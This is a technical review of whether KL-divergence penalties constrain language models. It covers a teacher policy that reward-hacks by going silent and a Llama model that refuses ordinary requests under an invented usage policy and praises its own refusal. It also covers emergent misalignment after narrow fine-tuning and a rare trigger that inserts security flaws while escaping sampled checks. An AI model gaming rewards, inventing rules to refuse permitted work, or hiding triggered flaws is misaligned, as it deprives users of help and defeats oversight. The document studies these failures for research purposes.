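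With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. Mixtral, writing as the student, replied with an empty line, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these empty replies into an episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it still used most of that budget to make empty replies more likely.

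As with the waiter, most of the policy's KL divergence from Mixtral came at the switch to silence. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
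| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 points, so chance does not explain the preference for the less optimised teacher. The judge was a weak model by later standards, but few people would disagree with it about a teacher who ignores a student.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. In long texts, though, many harmless changes in wording can use up a limit on the total.

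### What the experiment leaves open

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the baseline would do in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one of 22,026 real conversations, so they conclude that the policy probably diverged by more than 10 nats from the human text that Mixtral imitates.

That conclusion is a guess about the training data, and much of the argument depends on it. If blank worksheets or unfinished scripts are common enough in the data, Mixtral imitated its sources correctly and the policy exploited a real pattern in human text. The experiment would then show that 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence allow bad behaviour, but not that imitation errors caused it.

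Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their theorem concerns a learner that nobody could build, and the experiment covers only one environment. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple whatever reward it earns. The peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

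The peer-reviewed version also states that all leading language models are trained with KL regularisation, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent exceptions, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo.

### Tests on newer models

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ordinary KL penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores from the judge used in training without the quality those scores should measure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and measured quality with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The trained models hacked the judge in similar ways with no penalty and with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

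This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found in 2022 on older models. However, the experiment tested the penalty's weight, β, which does not fix the total divergence. A hard limit on divergence, like the one on the Mixtral teacher, might have given a different result.

Liu and colleagues also found a strategy that resembles the silent teacher's. When the Llama model was trained without a penalty, using judges that reason before scoring, it learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that the rules prohibited essays. gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high marks, so in this case even the stand-in for true quality was wrong.

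In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report the more encouraging finding that Qwen2.5 models kept their safeguards after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. They tested the models on five collections of harmful requests. They explain the result using the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the reference model's responses by reward. If a response's reward is statistically independent of its safety under the reference model, this reweighting doesn't change the rate of safe responses, whatever the strength of the penalty (β).

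The behaviour is preserved here because the reward doesn't depend on it, not because the divergence is small. A mathematics checker gives every answer to a harmful request the same reward of zero, so changing those answers would not increase the reward. In the silent teacher example, by contrast, the reward depended directly on the behaviour that went wrong.

When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in the safety rate by the square root of the χ² divergence. In the earlier two-answer example, where training at β = 1 raises the better answer from 10% to 23%, the bound is 44 percentage points. At β = 0.1 it exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change in the safety rate.

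### A pessimistic baseline

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious one. It keeps every still reasonably plausible hypothesis about the trusted people, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

In the waiter example, when the first customer in a hat arrives, one hypothesis gives tea, coffee and water probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives 1, 0 and 0. If both hypotheses count as plausible, the pessimistic imitator recommends tea with probability 0.5, never recommends coffee or water, and otherwise asks for help. A policy that always recommends tea now has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the imitator, the same as from the waiter himself.

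As long as the pessimistic imitator keeps the true description of the trusted people among its hypotheses, it never gives an action more probability than they do. KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) is then at least as large as KL(policy ‖ trusted people), so any upper limit on the first also holds for the second. If the trusted people would never do something, the policy can't do it either. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

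As a result, the policy loses some ordinary behaviour. The waiter recommends coffee 30% of the time, but the policy may not do so until somebody has answered a request for help. Requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities, added up over all steps, have a finite sum. But the probability of a request could still be one over the square root of the number of steps so far, which would mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

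Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model. Several models trained separately could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all of the models might miss the same possibility.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raised the broader objection that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do what the trusted people could not do themselves. One reply was that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past behaviour should be too. Another commenter answered that rewards remain a good guide in more new situations, since a person can recognise that malaria has been cured without being able to foresee or imitate the steps that cured it. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection, and claim only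 that their approach could lead to decently superhuman systems.

In a separate discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suggested that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. The arithmetic supports this when a plan depends on a single choice. If the baseline would pick a harmful plan 5% of the time, a policy that always picks it and then writes exactly as the baseline would has a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the baseline.

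One commenter on the Cohen paper proposed checking that the text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A separate limit on summaries could stop the silent teacher. If the summary "the teacher says nothing" fits one baseline conversation in 22,026, making it certain requires a KL divergence of 10 nats between the distributions of summaries. A limit of 1 nat on that divergence would prevent that and still allow changes in wording. Estimating such a small probability directly would require sampling tens of thousands of conversations, and someone would have to choose summaries that capture the behaviour.

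## Does divergence on one task predict how the model changes on others?

A developer who fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions can easily measure its KL divergence from the base model on those questions. Checking whether the model can still write code or refuse a dangerous request requires other prompts, and nobody can test them all. The chemistry measurement would be much more useful if it also predicted how the model changes on other tasks.

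Training a language model on one task usually changes its outputs on others, because the same weights produce them all. The definition of KL divergence does not guarantee this, since two models could have identical output distributions on every chemistry question and completely different ones on everything else. Researchers have tested how regular these changes are in forgetting, where a model loses abilities it had, and in emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

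### The divergence on the new task and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. If they are right, a developer can predict forgetting without data from the old tasks.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT and some with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The reward depended only on whether an answer was right or wrong, and they used no KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. The researchers then measured what each model had lost, using six benchmarks of common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction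 following and programming.

Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT, higher accuracy on the new task consistently came with forgetting, most of all in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Training language models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied possible predictors in a much smaller system. They first trained a three-layer network to label pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, using 500 of each. For the digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so "0" was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothes. Counting checkpoints taken during training, they collected about 500 results per method.

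In the digit task, a quadratic function of KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Models trained with reinforcement learning and with two different sets of SFT labels all fell on the same curve. For the language models, the same kind of fit explained 71% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fitted curve average zero. But that is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it isn't evidence that the remaining variation is noise.

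### Equally correct models at different distances

A task with many correct answers can be solved in many ways, some much further from the base model than others. Suppose the base network is given an even digit and assigns a probability of 0.18 to each of the five even labels and 0.02 to each of the five odd labels. The table compares three hypothetical fine-tuned networks, each of which assigns a probability of 0.001 to every label it has learned to avoid.

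| Labels used for an even digit | Chance of a correct label | KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) | KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "0" | 99.5% | 3.73 nats | 1.65 nats |
| "0" or "4", equally often | 99.5% | 2.74 nats | 0.97 nats |
| all five even labels, equally often | 99.5% | 0.21 nats | 0.08 nats |

The first two rows follow the two SFT labelings in the experiment. The third drops the wrong labels and keeps the base network's proportions among the correct ones.

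Shenfeld and colleagues used a target like the third row to test their explanation. For each picture, they calculated which always-correct distribution was closest to the base network's, drew labels from this "oracle distribution", and trained a network on them by SFT. That network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which is evidence against reinforcement learning having a protective effect of its own. In another test, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, and the two had the same balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the training method.

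The published formula for the oracle minimises KL(base ‖ target), which is infinite for every target that gives the wrong labels zero probability. Reversing the order and minimising KL(target ‖ base) gives the intended answer. The published formula also works if the target is allowed to give wrong labels a tiny probability.

KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) keeps growing as the fine-tuned network assigns less probability to wrong answers, even when this barely changes its answers. If the network in the last row lowered the probability of each odd label from 0.001 to one in a million, its divergence would rise from 0.21 to 0.90 nats.

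KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) was nearly as good a predictor in the digit task, with R² = 0.93. Total variation distance reached 0.80, while several measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58 and changes in the network's internal activations reached 0.52 to 0.55. The small difference between the two orders of KL is weak grounds for preferring one, especially since this comparison covers only the digit task. The gap between measures based on output distributions and those based on weights is much larger. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that no known mechanism explains why a shift on the new task should damage performance on the old ones.

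### Why training on a model's own answers moves it less

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its smaller divergence. It is on-policy, so the model trains on responses it has just written. It also makes wrong responses less likely, whereas SFT only makes given answers more likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods.

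| | Model's own current responses | Responses from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct and incorrect responses** | GRPO | SimPO |
| **Correct responses only** | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |

Models trained with the two methods in the left column forgot little and had small divergences at a given accuracy. SimPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, gave results similar to those of SFT. The results therefore depended on the source of the training responses, not on whether training used incorrect ones.

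A short calculation shows why. Let p be the base distribution over responses and S the set of correct ones. Sampling from p and keeping only the correct responses gives p restricted to S and rescaled, written p_S. For any distribution q that is always correct,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, so p_S is the always-correct distribution with the smallest divergence from the base. If the base model answers correctly 40% of the time, that divergence is 0.92 nats. An outside teacher's solutions add KL(q ‖ p_S), which can be very large if the teacher writes in a different style.

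Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, converges to the correct policy closest to the base model, but the proof only covers models with a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. The theorem also measures closeness by KL(fine-tuned ‖ base), whereas the divergence that predicts forgetting is KL(base ‖ fine-tuned).

Chen, Razin and colleagues also conclude in *Retaining by Doing* (2026) that on-policy data protects against forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and tested each on tasks it had not been trained on, including mathematics and safety. After training on general knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks under SFT, but none under GRPO.

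The KL penalty was not the reason GRPO caused little forgetting. Setting the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 instead of 0.05 left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. A simpler reinforcement learning method without GRPO's way of weighting responses also caused little forgetting, though models learned less with it.

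Their results complicate the calculation above. In a method they call Self-SFT, the model answers each training prompt five times before training starts, then trains on the correct answers. These answers are samples from p_S, the closest distribution that is always correct. Yet a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6 points on general knowledge after Self-SFT, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. A nearby target is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting, because repeated training on a fixed sample can move a model far from the distribution the sample came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less.

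In tests on two Qwen models, SFT with a new sample of responses drawn at the start of each pass through the data matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy, with little or no forgetting. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit of generating new responses at every step by generating them only once per pass.

A toy model by Chen and colleagues suggests how old abilities survive training on a new task. It represents a language model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that must move to match the new task. Minimising KL(new task ‖ model), as supervised fine-tuning does, drew probability away from the old curve. When the model covered 90% of the new task, it had lost 12% of its overlap with the old task. Minimising KL(model ‖ new task), as reinforcement learning does, moved the new curve and barely changed the old one.

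The result depends on using a mixture of two bell curves. When a single curve had to cover both tasks, the KL direction used in SFT lost 64% of the old overlap and the opposite direction lost 70%. Even with two curves, the reinforcement learning version began to forget when the new task was far enough away.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a mixture of two bell curves, one for the old task and one for the new. If the training data contain only the new task, minimizing KL divergence in the order SFT uses gives the old curve a weight of zero. Minimizing it in the opposite order preserves the old behaviour if the target distribution includes that behaviour. This condition assumes much of the conclusion, because a real reward for chemistry answers does not specify what the model should do on other tasks.

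### Cases where more divergence meant less forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the proposed law directly on two small models. They estimated KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) from 100 examples of the training task. Each table cell gives the divergence, followed by the average drop in points on the other tasks.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
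| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

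GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. Some of these reversals are small enough to be due to chance.

Across all 18 models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. To compare this with the R² of 0.71 from the other study, we have to square it, which gives 0.27, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. The rank correlation is only slightly higher, at 0.54, so a curved relationship is not the main reason for the weak fit. Without the six GRPO models, the ordinary correlation falls to 0.37, so much of the overall relationship comes from the contrast between GRPO and SFT, whose divergences in each row differ by a factor of 7 to 32.

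Comparisons across tasks are even less reliable, and no fixed number of nats marks the point where forgetting begins. Llama became slightly better at the other tasks after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, despite a divergence of 70.6 nats. Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on general knowledge, with a divergence of 3.0. Differences in response length may explain part of this contrast.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many models with different settings, while Chen and colleagues' table has one model per method and task, with a rough estimate of each divergence. Still, the table covers more varied conditions, and if the law held in general, it should have ranked the SFT models more accurately.

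### Replications in 2026

*GFT* (2026) supports the law. After training on mathematics, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters diverged further from its base and lost more of its abilities under SFT than under GRPO or the paper's own method. The paper compares only three methods, so many other differences between them could produce the same ranking.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests this more directly. It taught new facts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by several methods, measured the divergence per token on the training data, and compared it with losses in instruction following and mathematics. On the KUP dataset, larger divergences came with more forgetting for both models. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative.

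Each combination of base model and dataset had only six trained models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so neither the positive nor the negative results are strong evidence. They do show that the relationship does not appear in every small experiment.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues report a more direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and the version trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than the SFT version even though it diverged more from the base model. They suggest that preserving the model's internal mechanisms matters more than limiting divergence. They identified attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that were important for the science task in the base model, and 68% of these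 remained important after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

This is weak evidence against *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied one model and give no values for the divergences. Their reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the study does not compare the two methods from the same starting point. They also measured KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) on the old tasks, whereas the law concerns divergence on the new task. If the result holds up, though, a larger divergence does not necessarily mean a larger loss of ability even when both are measured on the old tasks, since some of the change may be in wording.

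The source of the SFT answers matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models trained by SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which comes from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen model trained by SFT also beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training data, so SFT does not necessarily cause forgetting. A model needs to change less when it already finds the teacher's answers likely, which fits the explanation in *RL's Razor*.

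Some later work relies on the law. *GFT* uses the average divergence as a stand-in for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes the relationship in its theory of continual training. Neither use provides evidence that the relationship holds, and conclusions about forgetting that rest on these uses may be wrong if it doesn't.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one task develops new bad behaviours outside it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 after training models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. When asked about everyday matters unrelated to code, the models sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views.

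A model fine-tuned on insecure code can fit that data in two ways. It can learn to write insecure code but behave normally otherwise, or it can learn to behave badly in general. Both models may give the same answers to programming prompts, in which case no measurement on those prompts can distinguish them. On other prompts, the first model stays close to the base model while the second diverges from it.

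*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why training finds the broad solution. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, the broad solution requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the broad misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour returned after very little training without the penalty. That would make sense if the penalty kept the model in a solution that ordinary training tends to leave.

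How close a model is to the base model therefore depends on what is measured. The broadly bad model is closer in its weights but further away in its responses to ordinary questions. A low divergence at the end of training is also no guarantee of what the next round of training will do.

### On which prompts should the penalty apply?

The most direct way for a KL penalty to favour the narrow solution is to apply it to prompts outside the training domain. The bad examples then change the model's answers within the domain, while the penalty keeps its other answers close to the base model's. The broad solution is penalised on every ordinary question, whereas the narrow one incurs almost no penalty.

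A developer can apply such a penalty without adding a term to the loss, by having the base model answer a set of ordinary prompts and mixing the answers into the training data. The SFT loss equals KL(data ‖ model) plus a constant, so training on the base model's answers minimises KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) on those prompts.

Kaczér and colleagues tested both versions, although they present them as different kinds of defence. In one, they computed a KL penalty on the same bad examples the model was learning from and added λ times the divergence to the SFT loss, where λ corresponds to β. In the other, which they call on-policy interleaving, they mixed the original model's answers to harmless prompts into the training data.

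They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples each. They then asked the model 24 open-ended general-conversation questions and 30 held-out questions from the training domain, repeating each question many times. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

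The other defences work as follows:

- **Activation penalty:** the loss penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
- **Persona vector:** during training only, the software adds a steering vector for "evil" to the activations, so that the weights do not have to move in that direction to fit the data.
- **Inoculation prompt:** during training only, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
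- **Selected safe examples:** the training data include 5% harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models find them much less likely than the original model does.

Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage within the training domain.

| Defence | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
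| KL penalty on the bad examples (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Activation penalty | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
| Selected safe examples (5%) | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |
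| Original model's answers to other prompts (5%) | 0.8 / 54.1 | 2.5 / 23.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 | 1.6 / 17.3 |

The KL penalty on the bad examples reduced general misalignment by 90–92%, so restraining a model on one set of prompts also restrained it on others. But the penalty cut misbehaviour within the training domain by 31–62% too. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want a defence that lets customers teach a model unusual behaviour in one area without harming its behaviour elsewhere.

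Holding the model to its original answers on other prompts left the narrow behaviour intact and reduced general misalignment by 77–94% with 5% of such data and by 90–98% with 50%. The penalty produced this narrow solution by covering the prompts on which the model was supposed to stay the same.

With a weaker penalty on the bad examples (λ = 0.03), general misalignment after the medical training fell from 19.8% to 10.3%, but the rate on medical questions did not fall. At λ = 0.3, general misalignment fell to 0% and the rate on medical questions to 6.6%. The penalised models were also more coherent. At λ = 0.1, they gave incoherent answers to 0.5–2.3% of the general questions, compared with 11–23% without a defence.

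Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected safe examples overall. But on a model with 32 billion parameters, the KL penalty left less general misalignment than 5% of selected examples did in three of the four domains. Adding more examples reversed this result. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between the defences mean little.

### The cost of the penalty on unusual tasks

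A penalty on departures from the base model does not distinguish bad departures from useful ones. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 is 8.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuning without penalty | Fine-tuning with KL penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
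| + and × swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Two harder sets of swaps | 1.0% and 0% | 34.3% and 37.7% | 1.0% and 0% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |

The penalised model learned nothing about the swapped operators, which none of the other defences achieved. Yet the penalty did no harm in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that the model had probably seen little of. A likely reason is that the base model is uncertain about Faroese but confident that 4 + 2 is 6, and overturning a confident prediction takes more divergence than settling an uncertain one.

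That reason explains slower learning better than complete failure. If the loss weighs both terms equally at every token and the penalty is KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), the loss is lowest when the taught token has a probability of about 1/(1 + λ), or 91% at λ = 0.1. With the opposite order, KL(fine-tuned ‖ base), that probability is still about 69% for a token that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model. Kaczér and colleagues don't state which order they used. With either order, the failure probably came from how the software scaled the two terms or how training progressed, and the model might have learned the swaps under a different setup.

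In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a larger weight β on the penalty led to lower accuracy. Training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with β = 0.1, and to 78% with β = 0.3. With β = 1, accuracy ended at 61%, slightly below where it started. With the persona vector, at the strength that worked best against emergent misalignment, accuracy fell to 38%.

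### From one set of prompts to another

The average KL divergence over a collection of prompts limits the share that can have a large divergence, and this limit can be calculated without further experiments. KL divergence is never negative, so if the average is K nats, at most a share K/t of the prompts can have a divergence of t nats or more. With an average of 0.02 nats, at most 1% of the prompts can have a divergence of 2 nats or more. If the collection is a large random sample of what users ask, roughly the same limit holds for users' other requests.

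A similar limit applies to any group of prompts within the collection. If requests about medicine make up a share w of the collection, their average divergence is at most K/w. With an overall average of 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2 nats for a group that makes up a tenth of the collection and 20 nats for one that makes up a thousandth. There is no limit for a group with no prompts in the collection.

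Emergent misalignment shows that a model can change a lot on prompts outside the collection. After the medical training without a defence, the share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from about 0.1% to 19.8%. A rise that large implies an average KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) of at least about 0.9 nats per response on those questions. A model that gave bad answers only to medical questions could have the same divergence on medical questions and almost none on general ones.

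For prompts they haven't measured, developers can rely only on patterns from past experiments. These patterns are most useful for comparing models that started from the same base and trained on the same task. For such models, a tenfold difference in divergence is a good reason to expect the model with lower divergence to have forgotten less, particularly if it trained on its own responses. Judging by the SFT models in Chen and colleagues' table, a 20% difference is not a good reason to expect this. Nor is a difference in divergence between a model trained on arithmetic and one trained on general knowledge.

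Adding the missing prompts to the collection solves only part of the problem. With the KL penalty, the medically trained model still gave misaligned answers to 1.6% of general questions, about 20 times the original rate. The minimum divergence for that change is only 0.03 nats, and an average that small could also come from a few harmless changes of wording. A developer has to make dangerous requests and read the answers to find out whether a model still refuses them after fine-tuning on chemistry.

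## Does the divergence reveal what a model intends?

Suppose a chatbot mentions a certain brand in one of every thousand answers about phones, and after an update it mentions that brand every time. KL(updated ‖ original) on such questions is then at least 6.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence when a reward model selects the best of about 2,700 answers. Chance does not select that strongly, but the divergence alone does not show that someone, or the model itself, wants the brand mentioned.

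KL divergence is the average evidence that a sample did not come from the baseline, so a large value means that something changed the probabilities. It does not identify what changed them. In the café example, a broken till that prints "water" on every order has no aim, yet it diverges from the baseline by 1.61 nats, while telling the model that the customer likes tea produces a divergence of only 0.60 nats.

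### Scoring a named goal

A better approach is to name a goal and check how well it predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of a policy's choices. One is the uniform distribution U, which gives every action the same probability. The other, G, assumes that the policy pursues the goal with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. They use the level of success that predicts best. The score is the average of log G minus log U over the policy's own actions, which equals

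KL(policy ‖ U) − KL(policy ‖ G)

The score is therefore the part of the departure from random choice that the goal accounts for.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The best G also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always walks to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

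With four directions, the score can differ from the divergence. Suppose the cheese is to the north. A mouse that always goes north and a mouse that always goes east both diverge from random choice by 1.39 nats. The cheese accounts for all of the northbound mouse's divergence but only 0.29 nats of the eastbound mouse's. Those 0.29 nats come from avoiding the cheese, because the measure also gives a positive score for consistently avoiding a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving the score a minus sign when performance is worse than random would distinguish avoiding a goal from pursuing it.

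MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure of goal-directedness would be of little use on a language model's own text. If the possible goals include "produce exactly this output", every fixed pattern of output looks perfectly goal-directed. So the researcher has to define goals by outcomes beyond the actions themselves, and must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. A low score does not rule out a goal, because the policy may be pursuing one that nobody measured.

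The same subtraction works with a model's default in place of random choice. In the café example, suppose the goal is to sell tea, and G is the baseline with the probability of "tea" raised and the other drinks kept in their original proportions. This goal accounts for all but 0.0004 of the 0.60 nats. But the prompt said only that the customer likes tea. A model predicting this customer's order can have the same probabilities as a model trying to sell tea, so we can't tell from even a nearly perfect score which one it is.

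### A chatbot as a control without intent

Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, used a language model to quantify humans' illocutionary intent, which is what a speaker is trying to do by saying something. For example, someone who tells a roommate that the milk has run out may be asking the roommate to buy some.

Rosen and Dale collected 4,045 replies to 179 comments in Reddit communities about Star Wars, Star Trek and dogs. They then had ChatGPT write 537 replies to comments from the same set, in the style of a community member. They treated ChatGPT's replies as a control because, they argue, learning to predict text gives a model no communicative intent.

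Rosen and Dale use convergence-entropy, not KL divergence. It uses numerical representations of word meanings to estimate how much of a comment a reader could recover from a reply to it, and it is higher when less is recoverable. After adjusting for the community and for the comment's length, author and upvotes, they found that ChatGPT's replies scored 2.71 bits lower than people's. They attribute this difference to human intent, though they call that interpretation playful.

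People strayed further from the comments they answered than ChatGPT did, but the study's explanation assumes that ChatGPT has no intent, which the study doesn't test. A reviewer suggested two other explanations. Models may learn to write text that is fairly predictable from what came before, and people who reply on Reddit instead of just voting may be those with something new to add. Reply length could also matter, because a longer reply has more words that might match the comment, and the reported analysis adjusts for the length of the comment but not of the reply.

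### Equal divergences, different changes

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that two distributions give to each text, not on what the texts say. If the chatbot used British spelling in one answer in a thousand and an update makes it do so in every answer, the divergence is at least 6.9 nats, the same minimum as for the phone brand. A change in layout, such as adding a heading to the top of every answer, can produce an equally large divergence.

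A change in a model's aims can also produce a much smaller divergence than a change in its spelling. Raising the share of answers that recommend a sponsor's phone from 10% to 20% can add as little as 0.04 nats. The total divergence also doesn't increase steadily with how long a policy pursues an aim. In the Mixtral experiment, once the teacher had switched to empty messages, continuing to send them added almost nothing.

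An average over prompts can hide an aim that rarely appears. Suppose a model matches its predecessor except on one prompt in 10,000, where it inserts a security flaw into a program at a divergence of 20 nats. The average divergence is then 0.002 nats, while a slight change of style can add 2 nats to every answer. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the trigger, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 30,000 prompts.

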